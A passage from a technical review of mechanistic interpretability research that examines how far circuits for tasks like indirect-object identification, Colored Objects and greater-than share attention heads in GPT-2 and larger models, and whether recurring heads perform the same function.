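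The inhibition heads are active on Colored Objects too, but they don't help. They attend to all three listed colours and to the answer from the solved example, without favouring the wrong colours. Replacing their outputs with their outputs from a contrast prompt that asked about a different object improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%. Head 19.1 mostly attends to the first token of the prompt, which often means a head is doing little.

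### How the 78% depends on the threshold

Merullo and colleagues used path patching in three stages to find heads that affect the output directly, then heads that affect the movers' queries, and then heads that affect the values of the inhibition heads or content gatherers. They kept the top 2% of heads at each stage. They searched only among heads and let the MLP layers recompute, so the resulting figure doesn't cover them.

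The two circuits together contain 32 heads. Three inhibition heads and the negative mover belong only to the indirect-object circuit, and three content gatherers belong only to the Colored Objects circuit. The remaining 25 are in both:

25 / (25 + 4 + 3) = 25/32 = 0.78

This is a Jaccard index, and it implies circuits of 29 and 28 heads. Two random sets of those sizes would share about two heads out of 384. Even if both sets were drawn from the same eight layers, they would share only about six, so chance does not explain the overlap.

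The exact percentage is less certain because it depends on the cut-off. Merullo and colleagues chose 2% because it was the smallest cut-off that contained the heads they had identified in both circuits. They report the overlap only at that cut-off and acknowledge that the field has no well-defined rule for deciding what belongs to a circuit. A stricter cut-off that removed ten of the shared heads, but none of the other seven, would lower the index to 15/22, or 0.68. A looser one that added ten heads to each circuit could put the index anywhere from 0.48, if none of the new heads matched, to 0.83, if all of them did.

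The rule as described also doesn't quite produce the published count. Two percent of 384 heads is about eight, so three stages would yield at most 24 heads per task, fewer than the 28 and 29 that the overlap implies.

The count also weights head 19.1 the same as the other six unshared heads, although it has the largest direct effect on one task and almost none on the other. The two circuits are most alike at the beginning and the end, and differ in the middle, where they determine which item the movers copy.

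### Comparison with two less similar tasks

Merullo and colleagues also traced greater-than and a task about capital cities ("The capital of France is") in GPT-2 medium as reference points. They reported overlaps of 17% to 25%, but these aren't comparable with the 78% because they are shares of each new circuit's components. About half of those components are MLP layers, which the two original circuits leave out. The last column of the table counts only heads and uses the same formula as the 78%.

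| Pair of circuits | Heads in each | Shared heads | Reported overlap | Jaccard index for heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object and Colored Objects | 29 and 28 | 25 | 78% | 0.78 |
| Greater-than and Colored Objects | 9 and 28 | 4 | 22% | 0.12 |
| Greater-than and indirect object | 9 and 29 | 3 | 17% | 0.09 |
| Capitals and Colored Objects | 7 and 28 | 4 | 25% | 0.13 |
| Capitals and indirect object | 7 and 29 | 4 | 25% | 0.13 |

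Colored Objects and indirect object identification clearly overlap more than the other pairs do. But the other overlaps aren't negligible, since random sets of these sizes would share fewer than one head on average.

The three heads that greater-than and the indirect-object task share are induction heads, like the two they share in GPT-2 small. Merullo and colleagues attribute the overlap to the repeated century in the greater-than prompt.

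The capitals task shows how much the measured overlap can depend on the cut-off. Four of its seven heads are movers from the other two circuits. Movers 15.14 and 17.4 also contribute, but too weakly to meet the cut-off. Including them would raise the overlap from four of seven heads to six of nine.

Merullo and colleagues had reasoned that this task might use the movers, because the model has to bring information about the country to the end of the prompt. The result supports this, although the movers work slightly differently here. They attend to "France" but raise the logit of its capital instead of simply copying the token.

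### Repairing the circuit

If the inhibition heads and the negative mover can work on colours as they do on names, making them attend to the wrong colours should improve the model's answers. Merullo and colleagues forced heads 12.3, 13.4, 13.13 and 19.1 to attend from the end of the prompt to the two wrong colours, with half of their attention on each.

| Heads with forced attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
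| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The full intervention corrected 441 of the 504 wrong answers and introduced no new ones.

The gain in accuracy alone is weak evidence of reuse, because Merullo and colleagues supplied the information that the model lacked. Head 19.1 lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong colours should improve the answers even if the rest of the circuit is not involved. Inhibition head 12.3 also has a small direct effect of this kind. The researchers therefore examined how the intervention affected the mover heads, whose attention they had not set.

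In the indirect-object circuit, inhibition heads change the movers' queries. If they do the same here, the movers should attend less to the wrong colours and contribute more to the right answer. On the 496 prompts that the model already got right, the movers' attention to wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. Their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Excluding the four heads with forced attention, heads that were originally more important tended to increase their contribution more (a rank correlation of 0.69).

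Head 19.1 can't have caused the change in the movers' attention, because the main movers are in layers 15 to 19 and a head can only influence the attention of heads in later layers. The inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so they can influence the movers' attention.

These downstream effects are better evidence of reuse than the count of shared heads, which can't show whether both circuits connect and use the heads in the same way. The intervention tested a particular connection known from prompts about names, and it had the predicted effect on prompts about colours.

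But this evidence is about heads that the 78% excludes. In the unmodified model, the inhibition heads slightly reduce performance on Colored Objects, so they don't help with both tasks. The experiment shows that GPT-2 medium has a mechanism that could help with both.

Merullo and colleagues speculate that the model can't use this mechanism because the necessary information arrives too late. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13, so the inhibition heads may run before the model has finished identifying which object the question is about. Larger models may avoid this problem by having more layers or spare copies of the inhibition heads.

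### A related test in GPT-2 small

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, tested the connection between S-inhibition heads and name movers in GPT-2 small. They split each head's output matrix into 64 parts that can each write along only one direction in the residual stream. In each of the four S-inhibition heads, one or two parts accounted for most of the head's interaction with name mover 9.9. Removing the strongest part from a single head usually reduced 9.9's preference for the right name by 7% to 14%, but had little effect for head 7.3.

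These directions encode a name's position rather than the name itself. Merullo and colleagues could make head 9.9 avoid either the first or the second name by replacing the output of head 8.10 with different amounts of its main direction. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that the position signal matters more than the name.

They then tried a new task, Laundry List. The prompt names several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must supply the missing one. The inhibition heads attended to the repeated objects without any intervention, as they do to the repeated name in the indirect-object task.

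To test whether their output could control the answer, Merullo and colleagues set it along three directions according to the position of the correct object. With three objects, accuracy rose from 64% to 86%. With eight, it reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four.

This is more direct evidence of reuse in GPT-2 small than the Colored Objects experiment, because the heads were already attending to the appropriate tokens. But Merullo and colleagues designed Laundry List to activate these heads, so the task can't show how often the model uses them elsewhere. On OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text, the heads were most active in lists and other places where the text should avoid repetition. This suggests that the model also uses them outside artificial prompts, although their activity alone doesn't show that they improve predictions there.

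### How far the building blocks generalise

Merullo and colleagues conclude that it may be possible to explain large language models with a fairly small number of building blocks that serve many tasks. The 78% overlap is limited evidence for this because they did not choose Colored Objects at random. They were already studying the task and noticed that, like the indirect-object task, it requires choosing from a list of candidates. They acknowledge that they can't confirm how general the circuit is beyond the tasks they studied. A high overlap between two tasks with similar solutions is a poor guide to the overlap between two arbitrary tasks, which the results for greater-than and capitals suggest is much lower.

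Those results support the narrower claim that induction heads and movers appear in circuits for tasks with quite different content, while the heads that direct the movers depend more on the task. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) similarly concludes from the study that circuits can be reused, but that researchers shouldn't assume they will be in a new setting. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* adds that the shared components may be general-purpose, so circuits that share them don't necessarily use the same algorithm.

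Some components may be reused when the same task is phrased differently, but not for other tasks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that give an instruction with prompts that give examples of the same task. On average, 73% of the heads it calls lexical task heads were the same for both kinds of prompt, but different types of task used different heads.

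In larger models, even similar tasks may use different heads. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each of their two main tasks. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet five of XL's ten indirect-object heads behaved similarly on Colored Objects, four as movers and one as a negative mover. Merullo and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to reach the same answer, so two tasks can use the same kind of mechanism without using the same heads.

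## Overlap measured automatically across many tasks

When two teams find circuits by hand, differences between the components they list can come from the tasks or from the teams' methods. Automatic methods remove some of this uncertainty by applying one procedure to every task. Most of these comparisons use edge attribution patching, which estimates the importance of every connection in a few runs of the model. In GPT-2 small, even circuits for unrelated tasks share a fair number of components, but most of these circuits can't do each other's tasks.

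### How edge attribution patching works

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, or edges, between its components. Measuring their effects exactly by ablation takes a separate run of the model for each one. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects at once from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the loss (here the task's metric with its sign reversed) changes as a component's input changes slightly. For the connection from component *u* to a later component *v*, the score is

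score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (gradient of the loss with respect to v's input)

Here z_u is the output of *u* on the original prompt and z′_u is its output on the contrast prompt. Their difference gives the size and direction of the replacement, and the gradient gives the effect of a small step in each direction.

This estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate all the way from one output to the other. If the loss is flat near the original prompt and steep further on, the gradient is close to zero and EAP gives an important connection a low score. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this by averaging the gradient along a path between the two prompts. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), works as follows:

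1. Run the model on the original prompt and the contrast prompt, and record every component's output.
2. Blend the token embeddings of the two prompts. With five steps, the blends contain 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the original.
3. Run the model on each blend, compute the gradients, and average them.
4. Multiply each average gradient by the difference in outputs to score the connection.
5. Build the circuit backwards from the output. At each step, add the connection with the largest score, ignoring its sign, among those that lead into a component already in the circuit. Finally, discard components that receive no input.

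Ignoring the sign of the scores keeps components that make the right answer less likely, such as the negative name movers. Simpler versions keep the connections or components with the highest scores, without building the circuit backwards.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the EAP-IG scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the exact effects. For subject–verb agreement, circuits found with plain EAP failed completely until they contained 1,000 connections, partly because EAP scored the connection from the token embeddings to MLP 0 too low. EAP-IG included that connection. On the indirect-object task, however, circuits from both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance when the methods used the logit difference, while circuits based on exact effects exceeded 80%.

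*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) also compared estimated effects with exact ones. Plain attribution patching recovered 70% of the five most important heads for the greater-than task in GPT-2, and a correction for changes in the gradient raised this to 83%. Among the indirect-object heads, plain attribution patching underestimated the effect of previous-token head 4.11 by a factor of 4.4. An error that large could leave a head out of one task's circuit and make two circuits look less alike than they are.

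### Overlap among nine tasks in GPT-2 small

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov compared circuits for nine tasks:

- indirect objects, gender bias and subject–verb agreement
- greater-than with years, with prices and with a list of numbers
- naming a capital's country ("Tirana, the capital of") and a country's capital ("Albania, whose capital")
- hypernymy, or naming the category a thing belongs to ("diamonds, and other", which should continue with "gems")

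The circuit for each task is the smallest one found that kept at least 85% of the model's performance. These circuits are based on exact effects or on a version of EAP-IG that measures how much the output probabilities change. The overlaps below are Jaccard indices.

| Pair of tasks | Overlap in components | Overlap in connections | Can each circuit do the other task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two versions of greater-than | 0.6 or more | about 0.4 | Largely |
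| Capital to country, and the reverse | high | about 0.4 | Largely |
| Hypernymy and capital to country | 0.58 | much lower than 0.4 | Only the hypernymy circuit, in part |
| Most other pairs | 0.25 or more | often 0.05 to 0.15 | Hardly at all |

The minimum of 0.25 may come mostly from MLP layers, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov counted together with heads. Two circuits that each contain all 12 MLP layers and 18 heads, with no head in common, would have an index of 12/(12 + 18 + 18) = 0.25. The paper's significance test treated every component as equally likely to be in a circuit, so it doesn't correct for overlap from shared MLP layers. The hand-found circuits for indirect objects and greater-than have an index of 0.06 when only heads are counted.

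Overlap in connections is more informative. Two random sets of 300 connections would share about three, for an index of 0.005, so even an index of 0.05 is about ten times what chance would produce. Some of this sharing is probably also general, since the connection from the embeddings to MLP 0 is important for many tasks.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also reports that circuits in Gemma-3-12B, a much larger model, overlap much more in components than in connections for every pair of tasks.

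### Whether one task's circuit can do another task

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov ran each circuit on the other tasks' prompts and replaced everything outside the circuit with its value on the contrast prompts. They scaled the results so that 1 is the performance of the task's own circuit and 0 is the performance on the contrast prompts. Most pairings of a circuit with another task scored close to 0.

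Across all pairs, component overlap and this cross-task score had a correlation of 0.86, but overlap predicted the score poorly for pairs in the middle of the range. The hypernymy circuit scored 0.61 on naming a capital's country, while the circuit for that task scored only 0.2 on hypernymy. The Jaccard index for this pair is 0.58 in both directions, so it can't predict the difference. The circuits for two versions of greater-than had a similar index, 0.64, and each performed well on the other's task.

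The likely reason is that the hypernymy circuit is much larger than the others. It also did moderately well on subject–verb agreement and gender bias. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov tried replacing the Jaccard index with the share of one circuit that the other contains. The new measure reflected the breadth of the hypernymy circuit but overestimated how well that circuit would do on greater-than.

A circuit that contains nearly all the components of a known circuit can still fail, because a few missing connections can disable it. The smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the components in the hand-found indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The corresponding figure for the greater-than task was 51%.

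Cross-task tests in newer models also suggest that circuits depend on what the model has to do. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) used EAP-IG to find circuits for ten tasks in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The circuits for arithmetic were similar whether the prompts used numerals or number words, but they differed from the circuits for spelling out an expression such as "2 * 1 + 3" without calculating it. Arithmetic circuits also performed poorly on language tasks, including one that involved working out the structure of a short sentence.

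### What removing a circuit damages

A circuit that cannot perform another task may still contain components that the other task needs. For example, if two tasks both depend on MLP 0, removing either task's circuit will disrupt both tasks. Researchers therefore also need to measure specificity, which is how much more removing a circuit harms its own task than other tasks.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (May 2026, later revised), Li and Subramani measured circuit overlap automatically in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, not in GPT-2 small. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

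For each example, they scored the components and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept in at least half of its examples. They then removed each circuit by setting its outputs to zero and measured accuracy. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when they remove its own circuit, minus its average loss when they remove the other tasks' circuits.

They repeated the experiment with individual MLP neurons and with a second scoring method, relevance patching (RelP), which computes the gradients differently. The table gives averages over five models. The third column shows the accuracy lost beyond what removing a random set of the same size caused, as a share of the model's original accuracy.

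| Unit | Scoring method | Extra loss compared with a random set | Specificity gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 56% | 0.7 |
| Components | RelP | 11% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 49% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 50% | 26.8 |

The component circuits from EAP-IG were important to their tasks but not specific to them. In the first version of the study, which used plain EAP, removing the addition circuit from Llama-3.2-3B caused a 99% drop on addition, and removing another task's circuit caused the same drop on average. The 5.4-point gap for RelP is harder to interpret because those circuits mattered little more than random sets, and a circuit that hardly affects its own task can't show much specificity.

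Li and Subramani also tried average outputs instead of zeros. The gaps were 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons, so the contrast between components and neurons doesn't depend on using zeros.

The component circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56 under EAP-IG, which helps explain the small gap. But even removing only the components that belonged to one circuit and not another usually harmed other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task. The exception was addition, where doing so removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

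### Why MLP layers dominate the shared part

Part of the overlap arises because the models have few MLP layers. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP layers, so the top 10% is 24 components. EAP-IG filled these places almost entirely with MLP layers. Any two sets of 24 layers chosen from 26 share at least 22, so their index is at least about 0.85. In the two Gemma models, the measured overlaps between tasks ranged from 0.62 to 1.00.

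The same arithmetic affects the specificity test, because a model that loses most of its MLP layers will probably fail at almost any task, whichever task the researchers used to choose those layers. The lack of specificity in the Gemma models is therefore weak evidence that the tasks use the same mechanism.

MLP layers also have an advantage in the ranking because the score for a whole layer combines the effects of thousands of neurons, while a head is a much smaller unit. Li and Subramani add that MLP layers plausibly do work that every task needs, such as storing knowledge and turning tokens into useful representations.

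In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP layers and three were attention heads. Li and Subramani examined what the heads do, but not the MLP layers. Head 4.10 attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text. Head 15.18 attends to the content of the prompt, with 34% of its attention on the digits in the addition task and 47% on the names in the indirect-object task. Head 9.21 divides its attention between the marker and the content. At least one of the shared heads therefore seems to gather relevant information for very different tasks.

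### Neurons and sparse features

Neuron circuits are more specific, but they vary from one example to the next. Li and Subramani also tested sparse features in Gemma 2 2B. These come from a separate network that learns to describe the model's internal state at any moment as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept.

| Unit in Gemma 2 2B | Average share of an example's circuit that recurs in at least half of the examples | Specificity gap, as a share of original accuracy |
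|---|---|---|
| Components | 91% to 100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| Sparse features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

The sparse features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. But their circuits were smaller, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons.

On the indirect-object task, removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own most important features greatly reduced the probability of the right name. Li and Subramani concluded that the recurring features encode the prompt template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. A list of recurring features would therefore omit the ones that select the name.

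Templates may also explain some of the specificity in other tasks. Each task has its own format, so neurons that process the format would appear specific to the task. The neuron circuits for the two sets of science questions, which share a format and a subject, had an index of 0.35 to 0.56, while no other pair exceeded 0.19.

### How much depends on the scoring method

Component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP for the same task had an index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. Changing the scoring method therefore altered the circuits more than changing the task did.

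RelP treats attention weights as fixed when it computes gradients, so its scores leave out any effect a component has by changing where a later head attends. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads influence the name movers this way.

The two methods also selected different kinds of components. In Gemma 2 2B, heads made up 0% to 17% of the EAP-IG circuits, depending on the task, and 39% to 81% of the RelP circuits. Li and Subramani found that neurons were more specific than components under both methods, which makes this finding more secure than any particular list of components.

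Using one method for both tasks avoids this problem, as in the comparison that found a 78% overlap in GPT-2 medium. However, the method can still bias the results, for example toward MLP layers.

### Shared and task-specific heads in GPT-2 small

Zhang and colleagues ran a related test on GPT-2 small. They had grouped heads, without using contrast prompts, by how widely twelve tasks used them. For each group, they kept only the part of the residual stream along the group's most important directions and measured how each task's logit difference changed.

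| Group | Change on its own tasks | Largest changes on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 9 general heads | +0.86 to +4.51 on all twelve | none, as the group covers every task |
| 2 greater-than heads | +0.32 and +0.40 | −0.50 on indirect objects, −0.30 on coloured objects |
| 2 verb-agreement heads | +0.53 to +0.80 | +2.20 on gender bias, +0.95 on gendered pronouns |
| 6 indirect-object heads | +0.67 | −0.53 on coloured objects, −0.46 on gender bias |

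The results suggest that GPT-2 small has both general heads and more specialised ones. The greater-than heads, mainly 9.1 and 10.7, helped only with greater-than. Zhang and colleagues write that the other ten tasks showed no notable effect, but they mark the drop on indirect objects as highly significant in their table. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover in the circuit found by hand, which may explain the drop. The verb-agreement heads were less specific, since they helped more with gender bias than with verb agreement.

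The nine general heads are 0.1, 0.9, 1.6, 1.7, 1.10, 1.11, 2.1, 2.7 and 2.9. Only 0.1 is also in the hand-found circuits for indirect objects and greater-than. Contrast prompts may have hidden the other eight. If so, hand-found circuits leave out some of the heads that tasks share most widely.

This test measures specificity differently from removing a circuit. Keeping a group's directions shows whether they carry useful information, but testing whether the model needs the group would require removing it. Li and Subramani's small gap for components may therefore not apply to GPT-2 small, especially to circuits made up only of heads.

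### Two explanations for high overlap

Li and Subramani offer two explanations for the overlap between component circuits. One is that a model may have general machinery that it uses for many tasks, which would make the shared part worth studying for its own sake. They cite *Circuit Compositions*, in which Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) found that circuits for similar string-editing operations overlap and can be combined to represent more complex operations. Combining them would be difficult if the overlap were only an accident of measurement.

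Alternatively, components may be too coarse a unit to separate tasks. If two tasks use different neurons in the same MLP layer, the layer still counts as a shared component. The low overlap between neuron circuits supports this explanation for much of the MLP overlap, but some neurons may still serve many tasks.

Both explanations can be true of the same model. In GPT-2 small, a shared MLP layer is weak evidence of a common mechanism. The evidence is much stronger for the three versions of the greater-than task, whose circuits share many connections and can largely do each other's tasks.

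## Whether a recurring head does the same job each time

Shared heads make a model easier to explain only if what researchers learn about a head in one circuit also holds in the others. In GPT-2 small, there is good evidence of this for a few heads, such as the previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11. For many others the question is open, often because researchers have described the head's function in only one of its circuits.

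### The recurring heads and their published roles

Eighteen heads appear in circuits for at least two kinds of task, if numerals, number words and months count as one kind. The roles below come from Wang and colleagues (indirect objects), Hanna and colleagues (greater-than), Lan and colleagues (sequences), García-Carrasco and colleagues (acronyms), and Mathwin and colleagues (pronouns). A blank cell means the head is not in the circuit.

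| Head | Indirect object | Greater-than | Sequences | Acronyms or pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Detects the repeated name | Feeds the early MLPs and the heads that carry the year | Detects repeated tokens | |
| 0.5 | | Feeds the heads that carry the year | No role given (months) | |
| 2.2, 4.11 | Attend to the previous token | | | Acronyms: attend roughly to the previous token |
| 5.5, 6.9 | Point to the repeated name | Carry the start year | | |
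| 5.8 | Points weakly to the repeated name | | No role given (number words) | Acronyms: brings information about earlier words to the end |
| 6.1 | | Feeds MLP 7 (number lists only) | No role given (all three) | |
| 7.10 | | Carries the start year | No role given (months) | |
| 7.11 | | Feeds MLP 7 (number lists only) | Carries sequence information to the end (all three) | |
| 8.6 | Turns the name movers away from the repeated name | | No role given (numerals, number words) | |
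| 8.8 | | Carries the start year | No role given (all three) | |
| 8.11 | | Carries the start year | No role given (number words) | Acronyms: copies the next letter |
| 9.1 | | Carries the start year | Writes the next member (all three) | |
| 9.7 | Backup name mover | | No role given (number words) | Pronouns: writes the pronoun |
| 9.9 | Copies the right name | | | Acronyms: copies the next letter |
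| 10.7 | Lowers the logits of names | | No role given (months) | |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | | | Acronyms: copies the next letter |

Nine more heads (1.5, 4.4, 4.10, 6.6, 6.10, 7.6, 8.1, 8.9 and 9.5) are in two or three of the sequence circuits but in no other kind of circuit. The table leaves out the verb-agreement heads, which come from a ranking with little evidence about what each head does.

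Some entries are less reliable than others. Twelve of the 18 heads are in a sequence circuit, but Lan and colleagues propose a role for only three of those twelve. In the greater-than column, the label "carries the start year" describes seven heads as a group. Hanna and colleagues plotted the attention and output of only two of them, probably 7.10 and 8.11, so the label is inferred for 5.5, 6.9 and 9.1.

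### Three explanations for a recurring head

A head may perform **the same operation on different content**, attending by the same rule and transforming what it reads in the same way while only the tokens differ. To show this, researchers would describe what the head does on one task, or on random tokens, and use that description to predict its attention and output on another task. Later components may still use the head's output differently.

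A head may also perform different operations in different contexts. Its W_OV matrix is fixed, but it can map unrelated kinds of input to unrelated directions in the residual stream. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 dimensions, enough for several such mappings. Convincing evidence would be two directions in the head's output such that removing the first harms only one task and removing the second harms only the other.

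Finally, a head may be on both lists **because of the method alone**. It might contribute about equally to every prompt, or the researchers' templates might share a feature unrelated to the tasks. Such a head should contribute just as much on control prompts that look the same but don't pose the task, or drop off the list when the template or cut-off changes.

### Heads whose behaviour carries over

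The previous-token heads are the clearest case of heads performing the same operation on different content. On random tokens, which contain no names or acronyms, heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the previous token more than any other head in the model. This behavior predicts what they do in both circuits.

In a similar test, Wang and colleagues measured how much each head attends from a repeated random token to its earlier occurrence, and heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three. This matches 0.1's role in the indirect-object and sequence circuits. However, its effect on the indirect-object task depends on the path. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 help through the values of the S-inhibition heads, but Wang and colleagues report the reverse effect through those heads' keys.

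The label "name mover" is probably too narrow for the heads that copy the answer. On repeated random sequences, most of the regular and backup name movers raised the logit of the correct next token, and the negative name movers lowered it. Head 9.9 copies a letter in the acronym task and a name in the indirect-object task, and analyses of its weights provide evidence of copying in both tasks.

Head 9.7 works against the right answer in the indirect-object task and helps produce it in the pronoun task, but it may be doing the same job in both. Wang and colleagues suggest that the head tracks the subjects of clauses and copies them. In the indirect-object task, the subject is "John", the wrong answer. In "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", the subject is Dave, and the model needs information about him to predict "he". Nobody seems to have tested whether this one rule explains both effects.

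Head 0.10 shows the risk of generalising from one circuit. It is a duplicate-token head in the indirect-object circuit, but it didn't stand out on repeated random tokens. Wang and colleagues found that on OpenWebText it mostly attended to the current token, but when that token was a repeated name, it attended to an earlier occurrence of the name. The circuit's description of 0.10 is accurate for repeated names but covers little of the head's other behaviour.

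### Heads 5.5 and 6.9: a position in one task, a year in the other

Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads, so they can use the same attention rule to supply the repeated name's position in one circuit and the start year in the other. In the name circuit, they attend from the second "John" to "went". In the year circuit, they attend from the second "17" to "32".

A single output could also serve both purposes. The residual stream at the attended position is a sum, and W_OV acts on each part of the sum separately. If the head attends almost entirely to one position, then

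output ≈ (token part) × W_OV + (position part) × W_OV + (everything else) × W_OV

In the greater-than task, the token part of the induction heads' output contains "32", which the MLP layers need. In the indirect-object task, the position part would locate the first "John", and knowing that the token is "went" is useless. This fits the finding that the S-inhibition heads hardly respond when the induction heads' outputs are replaced with those from a sentence with a different name in the same position.

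The two labels also reflect the papers' different contrast prompts. No name repeats in the indirect-object contrast prompts, so the induction heads have nothing to match, and Wang and colleagues measured the effect of the repetition itself. Hanna and colleagues kept the second "17" and changed "32" to "01". An induction head would still find the year, but would copy "01" instead of "32".

Hanna and colleagues' results fit this account. A head's queries and keys determine where it attends, and its values determine what it copies. When they gave the seven heads the queries and keys from the contrast prompts, performance fell by 15%. Giving the heads the values from those prompts disrupted the circuit entirely. So the two teams may have varied different halves of one operation and named the heads after the half they varied.

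This argument lacks an account of how the induction heads produce the position signal. It also lacks separate results for 5.5 and 6.9, since the 15% figure is for all seven greater-than heads together. A direct test would be to remove the position directions from the output of 5.5 and 6.9. If that harmed the indirect-object task but not greater-than, it would confirm that the two tasks use different parts of the same output.

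Whether that would count as one job or two depends partly on the purpose. The shared attention rule is more useful for predicting what the head does on new text, while the separate parts of the output matter more for changing one behaviour without disturbing the other.

### Head 9.1: incrementing a number or repeating it

The roles of head 9.1 seem to conflict more directly. In the sequence circuits, it raises the logit of the next member of the sequence, but the greater-than study's description of the group containing 9.1 implies that it raises the logit of the start year itself.

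The head's weights tend to promote both a number's successor and the number itself. Besides the successor score of 87% for numerals, Lan and colleagues report a copy score of 59%, the share of numerals for which the number itself is among the head's top five tokens. Both the successor and the number itself must therefore be in the top five for at least 46% of the numerals. The head's bias towards later values would still help with the greater-than task.

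Path patching offers a rough check on whether copying or incrementing matters more in the greater-than task. If the start year is 32 and head 9.1 only copies, its direct contribution raises "32" and the replacement from the contrast prompt raises "01". Both are wrong answers, so the swap should make little difference. If 9.1 instead raises the numbers that follow the start year, the swap should lower performance, because it replaces a contribution that raises right answers such as "33" with one that raises wrong answers such as "02". Hanna and colleagues found that 9.1 made a larger direct contribution to performance than any other head, which suggests that incrementing matters more.

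The check isn't conclusive, because imprecise copying would have a similar effect. A head that raised every number near 32 would raise some right answers, while one that raised every number near 01 would raise only wrong ones.

The head's input also differs between the weight test and the greater-than task. The weight test gives it a token that only MLP 0 has processed. In the greater-than task, Chen and colleagues traced the values that 9.1 reads at the start year and found that the largest contributor outside layer 0 was one of MLPs 1 to 3. These MLPs could change the representation of the year enough to change what 9.1 writes.

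Head 9.1 probably does similar work in both circuits, and "carries the start year" is too coarse a description of that work. Plotting 9.1's own output for each start year and comparing it with the published plots for the other heads would largely settle the question.

### How many heads have unrelated functions

All these comparisons use a few artificial prompts. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* and estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles.

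They trained one sparse autoencoder per layer, a network that splits the layer's attention output into sparse features. Its input is the outputs of the layer's 12 heads laid end to end, before the model mixes them. With 64 numbers per head, that makes 768. Every feature therefore has a slice of 64 numbers for each head, and the length of the slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature:

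share of head *k* in a feature = length of slice *k* / sum of the lengths of all 12 slices

For each head, Kissane and colleagues took the ten features in which that head had the largest share. They inspected each feature by hand, looking at text that activated it and the tokens whose logits it raised. They based the 90% estimate on these inspections. The estimate implies that at most 14 heads have a single role, and therefore that at least four of the 18 recurring heads have several.

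In GPT-2 small, the researchers found features that match roles in the published circuits, namely predicting names from the context, detecting duplicate tokens, continuing a sequence and suppressing copies. In one example, a succession feature is active on "suspects, aged 16 to" and promotes "17". That phrase is a range, like the greater-than prompt, and the feature increments the number. If head 9.1 writes features of this kind, the two roles in the table are more similar than their labels suggest.

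Many other features have no counterpart in the circuits. Heads in layers 0 to 3 mostly write features for single tokens and two-token phrases. Kissane and colleagues found features in layers 4 to 9 for groups of related verbs, kinds of assertion and descriptions of people or things.

The 90% figure has several weaknesses:

- It depends on how a person groups the features. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features, each for a different next token. A head whose ten features were all of this kind would have ten contents but one operation.
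- The ranking uses the weights and ignores how often a feature is active. A head that does one thing almost all the time could still have unrelated features in its top ten.
- The autoencoders are imperfect. In layer 8, which contains the recurring heads 8.6, 8.8 and 8.11, using the reconstruction closed only 76% of the gap in loss between deleting the attention output and leaving it intact. Of 30 randomly chosen features in that layer, the researchers could interpret 60%, the lowest figure for any layer in GPT-2 small.

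Even if the estimate were perfect, it wouldn't show whether a head does the same job in two particular circuits. Head 2.2, for example, could have several unrelated roles across ordinary text and still do the same job for names and acronyms.

The study also found differences among heads with the same label. Some induction heads respond mainly when a long passage repeats, while others generally need only a short match. Two heads labeled "induction" in a circuit diagram can therefore behave differently on other text.

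### A test with matched control prompts

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues published a test that can help identify heads that appear in a circuit only because of the method used to find it. Their single-run method, which they also used on the greater-than task, credits components for contributing to a prediction. They applied it to 100 indirect-object prompts and to matched control prompts with three different names. No name repeats in the controls, so a head that serves the task should contribute less there.

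On the original prompts, the procedure recovered the connections that Wang and colleagues had found by path patching. For example, the S-inhibition heads were the strongest input to the name movers' queries, but had a median rank of only 10 among the inputs to the name movers' keys.

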